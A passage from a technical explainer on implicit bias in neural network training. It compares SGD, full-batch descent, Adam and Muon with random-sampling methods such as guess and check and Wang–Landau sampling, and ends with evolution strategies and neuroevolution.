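### Why wide image classifiers escape the width theorem

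The width theorem depends on the inputs e₁, e₂, … being orthogonal. In a very wide linear network, the correlation between two outputs equals the cosine of the angle between their inputs, which is zero for orthogonal inputs. Images are rarely orthogonal, because brightness values are never negative and so two images have a positive inner product unless no pixel is nonzero in both. Images of the same digit overlap heavily.

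Even one overlapping training image constrains the output on a test image. In the earlier example of a very wide network, where the training and test outputs had a correlation of 0.5 and the training output was +1, the posterior's test output was positive 72% of the time. It would be positive half the time for an orthogonal test image. Many overlapping training images can constrain the output much more tightly.

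How generalization is measured also matters. Alexander and colleagues score only the directions orthogonal to every measurement, where a linear learner can rely only on a preference for low rank. An ordinary test image lies partly in the span of the training images, so fitting those images determines part of the prediction. The argument is also weaker for common activations such as ReLU, which is not an odd function. With one wide hidden layer of ReLU units, the outputs for orthogonal inputs still have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32.

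In their digit experiment, Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior using infinitely wide networks, and it still agreed closely with SGD. Infinite width therefore does not reduce guess and check to chance performance on images. It could still make guess and check worse than SGD, which has to be tested with measurements such as Peleg and Hein's.

### Large steps and label noise

The results so far concern small steps. Larger steps and noisy gradients add preferences of their own. The two-weight example from the discussion of rescaling, without its ReLU, shows them exactly. The product ab should equal 1, and r = ab − 1 is the error. A gradient step of size η on the loss ½r² changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives

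new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²r²).

The factor stays close to 1 when the steps are tiny, which is why a² − b² was constant in that example. When ηr is larger, the imbalance shrinks and the weights move toward a = b = 1, the flattest fit.

Large steps can keep r from settling near zero. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h, so gradient descent cannot settle where h exceeds 2/η. For example, a run that starts at a = 10 and b = 0.101 with η = 0.03 has an almost exact fit, but its curvature is 100 and the limit is 67. The error therefore roughly doubles and changes sign at each step, and the loss climbs from 0.00005 to more than 400 in twelve steps. By then the errors are large enough to shrink the imbalance quickly, and training settles at a fit with a curvature of about 8.

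Real networks show related behaviour. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) recounts how full-batch training tends to increase the curvature until the loss suddenly spikes. Training then recovers, and the loss continues to fall unevenly while the curvature stays near the threshold. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

Label noise has a similar effect at small step sizes. If every step adds a fresh random error to the target, r keeps fluctuating even at a perfect fit, where the weights would otherwise not move. With noise of variance 1 and steps of 0.01, the average of η²r² is at least 0.0001, so an imbalance of 100 falls to about 1 within roughly 46,000 steps. In larger models, label noise pushes the weights toward fits whose output is less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

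Finite steps also leave a bias when training is stable. Geiping and colleagues describe an approximation in which gradient descent with step η follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on the modified loss

L + (η/4) × ‖∇L‖².

For SGD, the penalty uses the average squared gradient of the individual batches instead of ‖∇L‖². Suppose two batches have gradients of +3 and −3. The full gradient is zero, so the penalty for full-batch descent is zero. For SGD with η = 0.1, the penalty is 0.025 × 9 = 0.225. SGD is therefore biased toward weights where the batch gradients differ less.

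In one family of models, theory can identify the solution that batch noise selects. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) studies a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, β = u² − v². All the weights start at the same value α. With infinitely small full-batch steps, a large α leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and a tiny α leads to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. For the equation 2β₁ + β₂ = 5, these fits are (2, 1) and (2.5, 0), so a small α favours sparse solutions.

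Pesme and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a continuous-time model of SGD reaches the solution that noise-free training would have reached from a smaller α. For each coefficient, the noise effectively multiplies α by exp(−2ηsI), where s is the mean square of the corresponding input and I is the training loss added up over time. Slower training makes I larger and the solution sparser. In experiments with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero in the true solution, SGD generalized better than full-batch descent. This benefit requires a sparse target, and the same bias could do harm if the target were dense.

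### Is the randomness necessary?

Geiping and colleagues tested whether an image classifier needs random batches to generalize well. They trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, computing each gradient on all 50,000 training images, and added changes to the training procedure one at a time.

| Training | Update steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
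| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Plus a cap on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Plus the SGD penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still altered the images at random. Geiping and colleagues also removed this randomness by training on a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image. Full-batch gradient descent reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD on the same set, so random batches are unnecessary for good accuracy on this task.

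Most of the original gap had little to do with which solution SGD favours. Longer training and the gradient cap, which brought the training loss close to SGD's, recovered 18 of the 20 missing points. The explicit penalty and the larger steps it allowed recovered nearly all the rest. This raised accuracy only slightly but cut the error rate substantially, from 6.2% to 4.3%. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient under the original settings did not close the gap, giving 61% accuracy with one form of noise and 79% with another.

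The experiment compares only accuracy, so SGD and full-batch descent may still learn different functions. It also doesn't test whether gradients are necessary, because the modified full-batch method still follows the gradient from small starting weights, with finite steps and an added penalty that imitates SGD.

### Adam, Muon and their margins

The term "gradient descent" covers optimizers that tend to reach different solutions. In its idealized form, Adam is the sign descent described earlier. Muon, a newer optimizer used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, works on whole weight matrices. It averages recent gradients and sets every nonzero singular value of the update to about 1, so the weights move about equally fast along strong and weak directions.

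*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that each optimizer tends to maximize its own kind of margin. The margin is the lowest score a network gives to the correct answer on any training example after its weights are scaled to size one, where the definition of size depends on the optimizer.

| Optimizer | Idealized update | Size of the weights |
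|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Follows the gradient | Root of the sum of squares |
| Adam | Follows the gradient's signs | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon | Sets nonzero singular values to 1 | Largest singular value in any weight matrix |

The first two differ even for a linear classifier trained on a single positive example, (2, 1). With gradient descent, the direction of the weights tends to (2, 1). Sign updates increase both weights equally, as they did in the regression example, so the direction tends to (1, 1). Both classifiers fit the example, but the one trained with gradient descent labels the new input (1, −1.5) positive, and the one trained with sign descent labels it negative.

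Gronich and Vardi's theorems cover networks with smooth activations in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The smoothness requirement excludes ordinary ReLU. The theorems also assume that the step size shrinks and that the direction of the weights converges. They guarantee only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which may not be the maximum. In tests on 2,048 handwritten digits, each optimizer achieved the largest margin of its own kind or came close. Adam achieved a smaller margin than a method that uses the signs of averaged gradients directly.

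Small implementation details can change these limits. Practical versions of Adam and Muon add a tiny constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi leave it out for Adam because they argue it is negligible in ordinary training. As the loss approaches zero, however, so do the gradients, and the constant eventually dominates the denominator. Earlier work found that Adam then maximizes the same margin as gradient descent. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that the same is true of Muon on linear classification when it uses the constant and a fixed number of steps to approximate the singular values. Its weights stay within a bounded distance of those of gradient descent. The theorem that describes a real run depends on how far the loss falls before training stops, so limits at infinite time are a weak guide to the result of a finite run.

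### Learning features in order or all at once

Muon also changes the order in which a network learns. In the two-layer linear model, Jacobs and Burkholz give the growth rate of each singular value θ under idealized full-batch Muon as √θ until it reaches its target. With the same targets of 2 and 1 and the same tiny start, the two singular values stay equal until time 2, when one reaches its target of 1. The other reaches 2 at time 2.8. Muon therefore skips the stage of gradient descent in which the network has learned almost nothing but the stronger direction.

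Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon. One task had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all connected through a shared layer, with the same simple rule linking every pair. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. The network trained with SGD learned the shared rule and got the other pairs right. The one trained with simplified Muon fitted the training pairs perfectly but failed on the rest, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank, a measure of how many directions the layer uses.

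A similar difference appeared in a small transformer trained to continue sequences of the numbers 1 to 8, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, the model could count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly on steps of −2.

Learning everything at once can also help. In another experiment, each digit image contained an extra pixel whose position gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD mainly learned the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but when it was bright, SGD mainly learned the pixel and Muon did better. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, found that Muon beat Adam by 2 to 5 percentage points on a benchmark of 3D shapes, for all three architectures they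 tried. Muon's solutions had higher-rank weights and were sharper, with a maximum curvature 5 to 22 times that of Adam's. But Muon did worse than Adam on one set of molecules.

Jacobs and Burkholz argue that ordered learning is lost mainly in full-batch training. Muon discards the size of the gradient, but batch noise restores some of that information. When the true gradient is small compared with the noise, its sign is estimated correctly only slightly more than half the time, and the average update becomes proportional to the gradient. For strong noise, the growth rate becomes √θ(λ − θ) after a change of time scale.

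In the example, that formula puts the weaker singular value at 31% of its target when the stronger one reaches half, compared with 0.14% under gradient descent. So in this theory, noise restores the order in which the singular values are learned but little of the delay between them, at least with two layers. More layers sharpen the separation, and Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that modelling the noise as equally strong in every direction may hide some of the effect. They also found that vision and language models trained with smaller batches had lower-rank representations. But Dragutinović and colleagues used random batches in the pixel and shared-rule experiments and still saw Muon behave differently from SGD, so batch noise does not always restore SGD's behaviour.

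Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimizers for the solutions they produce as well as for speed. They trained small networks with identical starting weights on three versions of a digit task in turn. Compared with networks trained with SGD or a variant of Adam, those trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for interactions between weights, forgot less of the earlier versions and had representations with a lower effective rank.

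The posterior depends on the architecture, the prior and the data but not on the optimizer, so it cannot match every optimizer if they return different functions. The mismatch need not be large. If one optimizer always returned a function from some set and another never did, the posterior could still give that set a probability of one half, and C could be as low as 2 for both. So when optimizers differ, at least one of them is not sampling exactly from the posterior, but a strong theorem about guess and check could still apply to them.

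Pascanu and colleagues also consider the objection that changing the model could achieve whatever a new optimizer does. Their example is a method that replaces each weight with a power of another variable, which makes small weights grow slowly and leads to sparse networks. Scaling each weight's update by a power of the weight's current size has the same effect on gradient descent without changing the model. The two changes are not equivalent for guess and check, because drawing the new variables from a Gaussian distribution changes the prior over functions, while changing the update rule has no effect.

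## Experiments that compare random sampling with gradient descent

Gradient descent matches guess and check exactly in some linear models and ends up far from it in others. The proofs don't cover the networks that people normally train, so five groups have run experiments since 2020 comparing random sampling with gradient training. Their results seem to contradict each other.

### Counting functions on a hundred images

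Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each setting. Each run started from new random weights and normally stopped after the first epoch with no training errors. The researchers counted how often the trained networks produced each labelling of 50 or 100 test examples, and estimated that labelling's posterior probability with the Gaussian-process approximation for infinitely wide networks.

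In the digit experiment described earlier, the average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The same few tens of labellings, out of about 10^30 possible ones, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given labelling typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers also found good agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST collection), for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias.

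Their explanation for the match is informal. Posterior probabilities vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude among the functions that fit. If one function fills 10^50 times as much of weight space as another, it probably also has the larger basin of attraction, even though many other things affect basin size. If so, the match should get worse when the posterior favours some functions less strongly, and it did. With 20% of the training labels randomized, the average test error was 13.4% for gradient training and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

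More data had the opposite effect. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits, the probabilities became more concentrated on a few accurate labellings, and the two methods agreed more closely.

Test error also depended on the optimizer's settings. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss when there are two classes), raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the step size then reduced it to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches generalized better instead. Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order, although the change in batch size changed the error by more than the gap in error between SGD and the posterior.

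They compare probabilities on a logarithmic scale, which suits numbers spanning so many orders of magnitude but makes a factor of ten look small. For example, if the posterior returned the error-free labelling 50% of the time and SGD returned it only 6% of the time, the two would still agree to within a factor of ten.

The ratio between a labelling's probabilities under the posterior and under SGD also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose each image is misclassified independently, with probability 1.61% under the posterior and 1.88% under SGD. With 100 test images, the error-free labelling is 1.3 times as likely under the posterior as under SGD. With 10,000 images it is almost a trillion times as likely, although the average accuracies are the same. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images are roughly independent, so real ratios probably grow similarly. They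 couldn't check this directly, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* raises a different objection, that a posterior for infinitely wide networks doesn't apply to practical ones. Running guess and check on a finite network avoids this problem.

### Guess and check at equal loss

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, compared random sampling with SGD on LeNet, a small image classifier. Their sampling method, guess and check, redrew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network correctly classified a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes. The network had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit those images and still get the entire test set wrong. Yet the networks found by guess and check were much more accurate than linear models and about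 as accurate as SGD-trained networks with the same loss. They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this result.

If a ReLU network already classifies every training image correctly, multiplying one layer's weights by ten lowers its loss without changing any classification. Chiang and colleagues therefore scaled each layer's weights to a standard size before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared guess and check with SGD within each bin. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on the paper, Chiang acknowledges that SGD does much better without the bins, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses.

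SGD and guess and check can have the same accuracy within each bin of normalized loss and still differ in average accuracy. Suppose networks with low normalized loss are 96% accurate and those with high normalized loss are 82% accurate, whichever method produced them. If 99% of SGD runs but only 1% of guess-and-check draws have low normalized loss, SGD averages 95.9% and guess and check averages 82.1%. C in the bounded-ratio test is then at least 99, because SGD reaches the low-loss bin 99 times as often. Agreement within bins would mean that SGD's advantage comes entirely from reaching lower normalized loss. It wouldn't mean that a typical fitting solution is as good as SGD's, which is what matters for theorems about guess and check.

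Guess and check was too slow for more images or classes, so Chiang and colleagues switched to two other gradient-free searches. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes to the best network so far. The networks they found generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, which is evidence that good generalization doesn't require gradients. But both searches move step by step from a starting point, so they have their own basins of attraction and don't return solutions in proportion to volume. Chiang says in the talk that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

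### How initialization changed the result

Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check comparison and traced the apparent match to SGD's starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang's experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. They also tested Kaiming initialization, the standard method, which scales each layer's starting weights to its number of inputs. SGD's average then rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's stayed about the same.

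The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check here, because it doesn't change how a ReLU network classifies an image, but it does affect SGD. LeNet has five layers, so if we ignore the bias terms, weights drawn from −1 to 1 give outputs 5^5 = 3,125 times as large as weights drawn from −0.2 to 0.2. An output of 0.01 in favour of the correct class becomes 31. Under the logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient includes a factor of 1/(1 + e^z), where z is that output, so the factor drops from about 0.5 to 3 × 10^-14. With the larger starting weights, SGD practically stops once it classifies every training image correctly, even if some images are still close to the decision boundary. With smaller starting weights, it keeps moving the boundary away from them.

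Chiang and colleagues had therefore compared guess and check with a version of SGD that stopped too early. But longer training doesn't explain the whole difference. Peleg and Hein also stopped properly initialized SGD after one pass through the data, when its normalized losses were similar to those of guess and check. SGD was still more accurate, both within each loss bin and overall.

These averages place almost no limit on C. A learner that returned SGD's networks 86% of the time, and networks that got every test image wrong the other 14%, would also average 82.8%, with a C of only about 1.2. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the shortfall comes from a few terrible networks or from most of the networks.

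In another experiment, Peleg and Hein used 500 networks found by guess and check as starting points for SGD. Almost all of them improved, and the average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, so most draws had contributed to guess and check's lower average. The final networks had about the same accuracies and normalized losses as those trained from ordinary starting weights, so starting from a perfect fit gave SGD no advantage. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the training data.

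### The dispute over width and depth

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that guess and check improves as networks get wider. But when Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet from 269 to 43,746 weights on the digit task, SGD's accuracy rose with width, while guess and check's accuracy and its chance of fitting the training images stayed about the same. Results were similar for a fully connected network and a small ResNet, and on a pair of classes from CIFAR-10, except that guess and check improved slightly with width among the narrowest LeNets. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

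The two groups disagree because they normalize the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues divide a network's output by the product of its layers' norms (the square root of the sum of each layer's squared weights). This works for networks of the same shape but can mislead when widths differ. For example, a layer that copies its inputs unchanged has a norm of 2 if it has 4 units and 4 if it has 16. Over five such layers, the products are 32 and 1,024, although neither network amplifies its input. The wider network's output is divided by a number 32 times as large, so it needs a much larger margin to land in the same loss bin. Wide networks can then look better within a bin because only those with larger margins fall into it.

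Peleg and Hein instead divide by an estimate of how steeply the output can change as the image changes, which approximates the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Within bins of this normalized loss, guess and check got *worse* as width increased. Their measure isn't exact either, because they check the slope only at the training and test images and can miss steeper places. Their main conclusion about width doesn't depend on this measure, because they base it on average accuracy over all the networks that fit the training data, without binning them.

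As Peleg and Hein added layers, guess and check became less accurate and less likely to fit the training data. SGD also got worse on harder pairs of classes but held steady on easy ones such as 0 and 7. Since guess and check has no optimizer that could cause the harm, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and Alexander and colleagues proved that depth helps guess and check in matrix factorization.

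SGD also misses good solutions in narrow networks. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalized well when they trained it on 400 images, but with only a few training images, SGD didn't find weights that generalized comparably well. Fan and colleagues studied this puzzle by measuring local volume.

Most of these experiments used at most 32 training images, but a check on the digits 0 and 7 used up to 128. Guessing labels at random would get all 128 right about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. Guess and check could finish only because the architecture strongly favours functions that separate these digits, so the experiments that show a large advantage for SGD also provide evidence of a strong architectural bias.

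### Wang–Landau sampling

The Wang–Landau algorithm (2001) can handle larger training sets than guess and check because it explores weight space with a guided random walk. It estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, including combinations that independent draws would almost never produce.

Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. With N weights, these counts add up to 2^N. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of g for every combination and then repeats these steps:

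1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.72, and add one to that combination's count of visits.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reset the counts, replace f with its square root, and continue.

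To see why this works, suppose combination X contains 1,000 times as many networks as combination Y. A walk that accepted every change would spend 1,000 times as long in X. If the estimates of g have the correct ratio, the walk accepts every proposed move from X to Y but only one in 1,000 from Y to X, so it spends equal time in each. If the estimate for X is too low, the walk visits X too often, and each visit raises the estimate. Taking the square root of f makes later corrections smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 of these reductions, when ln f had fallen from 1 to 2^-17.

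To predict the result of guess and check, they find the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The number of these networks falls so quickly on either side of this peak that a randomly chosen one would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The algorithm only needs to find the ratios between the counts at different accuracies, not their absolute size.

### Where random sampling does better

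In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Wang–Landau methods on networks with real-valued weights. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of volume in weight space. For their larger networks, they simulated the weights as atomic positions and the loss as energy, which let them move all the weights at once. They bounded the weights because the volume could otherwise be infinite.

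At each level of training loss, the experiments compared the test performance of the most common networks, or the average over all networks, with that of SGD runs when they reached the same loss.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Result at low training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class spiral | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Random sampling better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Random sampling better |
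| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Random sampling better, 76% against 68% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Random sampling better |
| Polymer properties | 449 | 38,501 | Random sampling slightly better or equal |

For the polymer task, Yang and colleagues trained only a small network on top of a fixed pretrained language model, so the result provides little evidence about language models as a whole.

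The advantage shrank as networks got wider. On a spiral task with real-valued outputs and 250 training examples, it was clear at a width of 30 and gone at a width of 1,000, where the network had more than a million weights. Yang and colleagues used Adam in this experiment because SGD did much worse. They found a similar trend with width on the house-price, digit and polymer data.

These results partly agree with Peleg and Hein's, since in both studies gradient training improves relative to random sampling as width increases. In Peleg and Hein's study, SGD's advantage grows, while in Yang and colleagues' study, random sampling loses its advantage. The effect of depth is less consistent. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), a forerunner of Yang's study, found that typical solutions that fit the training data on a spiral task got better with depth.

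One weakness is that Yang and colleagues match networks by their ordinary training loss. Peleg and Hein reject this method for ReLU classifiers with no training errors, because rescaling the weights changes the loss but not the classifications. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the house-price and polymer tasks, where the network outputs a number and rescaling the weights changes the prediction.

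Random sampling had an even larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits the training data long before it generalizes. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up by members of the same group, gradient-based optimizers lowered the loss so quickly that networks became trapped in solutions that generalize badly. The researchers compare this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass instead of a crystal. They also built an optimizer based on Wang–Landau sampling that eliminated the delay between fitting and generalizing. Among the solutions that fit the training data in this setting, those that generalize well occupy more volume, but gradient training first reaches ones that generalize badly.

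### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues suggested that training set size explains the conflicting results. Peleg and Hein had used very few examples and found that SGD did better, while Yang and colleagues had used more and found that random sampling did better. To test the sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues ran Wang–Landau sampling with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used three convolutional networks with between 75,958 and 151,862 binary weights.

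The gradient-trained networks used BinaryConnect, which stores a real-valued version of each weight but uses only its sign to compute the network's output. The gradient updates the real-valued version. These updates used Adam, so this isn't a test of plain SGD. The table gives test accuracy for the base network.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
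|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, full-batch training led by 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples and by 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data increase. They see the biases of the optimizer and the architecture as complementary, with the optimizer's bias essential when data are scarce and the architecture's more important as the amount of data grows.

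But whether random sampling caught up depends on how one measures the gap. Differences in accuracy tend to shrink when both methods approach 100%, and they shrank on both datasets. The ratio of mistakes shrank on only one. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

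Most of the narrowing also happened between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, mini-batch training's lead over random sampling grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. On the base MNIST network, mini-batch training did much worse than full-batch training with 600 examples, and its accuracy varied more between runs, so its smaller lead there may partly reflect poor optimization.

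Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak in the count of fitting solutions sharpens as data increase, so typical solutions have more similar accuracies. This could make C larger even as the accuracy gap shrinks. If the logarithm of the count falls off roughly like a parabola, its drop at the accuracy of the trained networks is proportional to the sharpness of the peak times the square of the gap. On MNIST, the squared gap to full-batch training fell by a factor of five between 30 and 600 examples. If the peak became more than five times as sharp over that range, solutions as accurate as the trained networks became rarer among all fitting solutions.

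The experiments can't settle this for most cases, because each sampling run covered only about ten percentage points of test accuracy around the peak. With 30 examples, the trained networks' average accuracy was well outside that range. The walk also stayed within five training errors of a perfect fit, so it could have missed solutions reachable only through networks with more errors.

Binary weights can't be rescaled, which removes the dispute over how to normalize the sampled networks. But they may also exaggerate gradient training's lead over random sampling. In the binary perceptron, typical solutions are isolated, and the rare solutions that algorithms find can generalize better. If binary deep networks behave similarly, the lead that gradient training still has at 600 examples may be smaller in ordinary networks.

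### Data size, width and scale

The number of training examples can't fully explain the conflict. On handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues used 250 training images, fewer than the 300 in Pakman's middle setting. Yet random sampling led by 8 points in Yang's experiment and trailed full-batch training by 17 points in Pakman's. Pakman's network was much larger, with 0.004 training examples per weight, compared with about 0.7 for Yang's 362-weight network.

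The ratio of examples to weights doesn't explain everything either. Mingard's digit network had about 1.9 million weights and 10,000 training images, or 0.005 examples per weight, which is close to Pakman's ratio, yet SGD and the posterior were almost tied. That task had only two classes, and the network had real-valued weights. Mingard's posterior was also an infinite-width approximation, so no one knows how much of the agreement would remain with exact sampling from the finite network.

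In both Mingard's and Pakman's experiments, more data generally brought random sampling and gradient training closer, at least in average accuracy. Greater width helped gradient training more than random sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiments and in Yang's. In Pakman's, random sampling improved with width too, and full-batch training's lead over it barely changed on MNIST. Initialization can matter more than data or width. In Peleg and Hein's test, changing only the starting weights shifted SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points. A measured gap between SGD and random sampling therefore applies only to the particular way SGD was run.

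If a theorem about typical solutions guarantees that guess and check has low average error, the guarantee also holds for SGD in any setting where SGD generalizes better, even if C is enormous. The guarantee can fail for SGD where random sampling does better, as in small networks, in grokking, and in Mingard's test with randomized labels. In that test, the posterior's average error was 5.8%, while the trained networks' error was 13.4%. None of these experiments measures how often SGD finds functions that are extremely rare under the posterior.

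The networks in these experiments are also far smaller than current models. Even with Wang–Landau sampling, Pakman's longest run took 645 hours, or almost four weeks, for a network with about 150,000 weights and 600 training images. At every step, the algorithm had to test the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. Yang and colleagues used networks with up to a million weights, but only 250 training examples.

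Large language models normally don't predict every word of their training text correctly, so a comparison would have to count a network as fitting the data when its loss is below some threshold, and then sample networks that meet it. None of these methods can do that for models with billions of weights. Alexander and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks.

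## Evolutionary methods compared with gradient descent

Guess and check ignores the score of a failed draw, while evolutionary methods use each score to choose where to search next. Using the scores makes evolutionary methods fast enough to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, a scale that guess and check and Wang–Landau sampling cannot reach. Whether an evolutionary method resembles gradient descent depends on how it uses the scores. The genetic algorithm described earlier uses them to select mutants, while an evolution strategy (ES) uses them as weights in an average over mutants. If an ES first subtracts the average score, a mutant that scored below average also contributes, by pushing the network in the direction opposite to its mutation.

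### Averaging and the smoothed score

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ, where higher is better, and let ε be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The smoothed score is the average score of networks scattered around θ:

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)].

The perturbed weights w = θ + σε have a Gaussian density centred on θ, proportional to exp(−‖w − θ‖²/2σ²). Moving θ doesn't change the score at any w, only the density there. The derivative of the density with respect to θ is the density times (w − θ)/σ², which is the density times ε/σ. Therefore

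∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) × E[F(θ + σε) ε].

The ES update replaces the expectation with an average over N random perturbations, so its expected direction is the gradient of F_σ. The update doesn't require the derivative of F. Suppose F is 1 when a single weight is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient of F is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient ascent never changes the weight. With σ = 1, the smoothed score F_σ at a weight of −1 is 0.16 and its slope is 0.24, so ES moves the weight toward the jump.

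For a smooth F and small σ, F_σ is approximately F plus σ²/2 times the sum of F's second derivatives. If the curvature is the same everywhere, this adds only a constant and the gradient doesn't change. Otherwise, smoothing favours broad peaks over narrow ones. For example, suppose there are two bell-shaped peaks along one weight, one with height 1 and width 0.1, the other with height 0.8 and width 1. At σ = 0.01 smoothing barely changes their heights, but at σ = 0.5 they become 0.20 and 0.72, so the broader peak is now higher.

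*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2018 experiment in which Joel Lehman and others saw this effect. They trained a network with nearly 167,000 weights by ES and by a method that estimates the gradient of F directly. The ES networks kept more of their performance when the researchers perturbed the weights.

### Selection with small mutations

Selection can also approximate gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a single network with loss U. At each step, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight. It always accepts this mutation if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−βΔU), where ΔU is the increase in loss and β sets how strict the selection is.

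Consider a small mutation ε and its opposite, −ε. One lowers the loss and the other raises it by about the same amount, |ε·∇U|. The method always accepts the first and accepts the second with probability of about 1 − β|ε·∇U|. The two moves therefore don't quite cancel, and averaging over all mutations gives

average step = −(βσ²/2) ∇U.

The average update is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and each weight also receives random noise of variance σ² per step. In the limit of small mutations, the process is exactly the Langevin dynamics described earlier, with temperature 1/β, so it has the same difficulty crossing barriers.

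If the method never accepts a worse network, β is infinite and the average step becomes −(σ/√(2π)) ∇U/‖∇U‖. This step has the same direction as gradient descent, but its length no longer depends on how steep the loss is. Whitelam and colleagues also saw the correspondence in simulations with finite mutations, for both shallow and deep networks.

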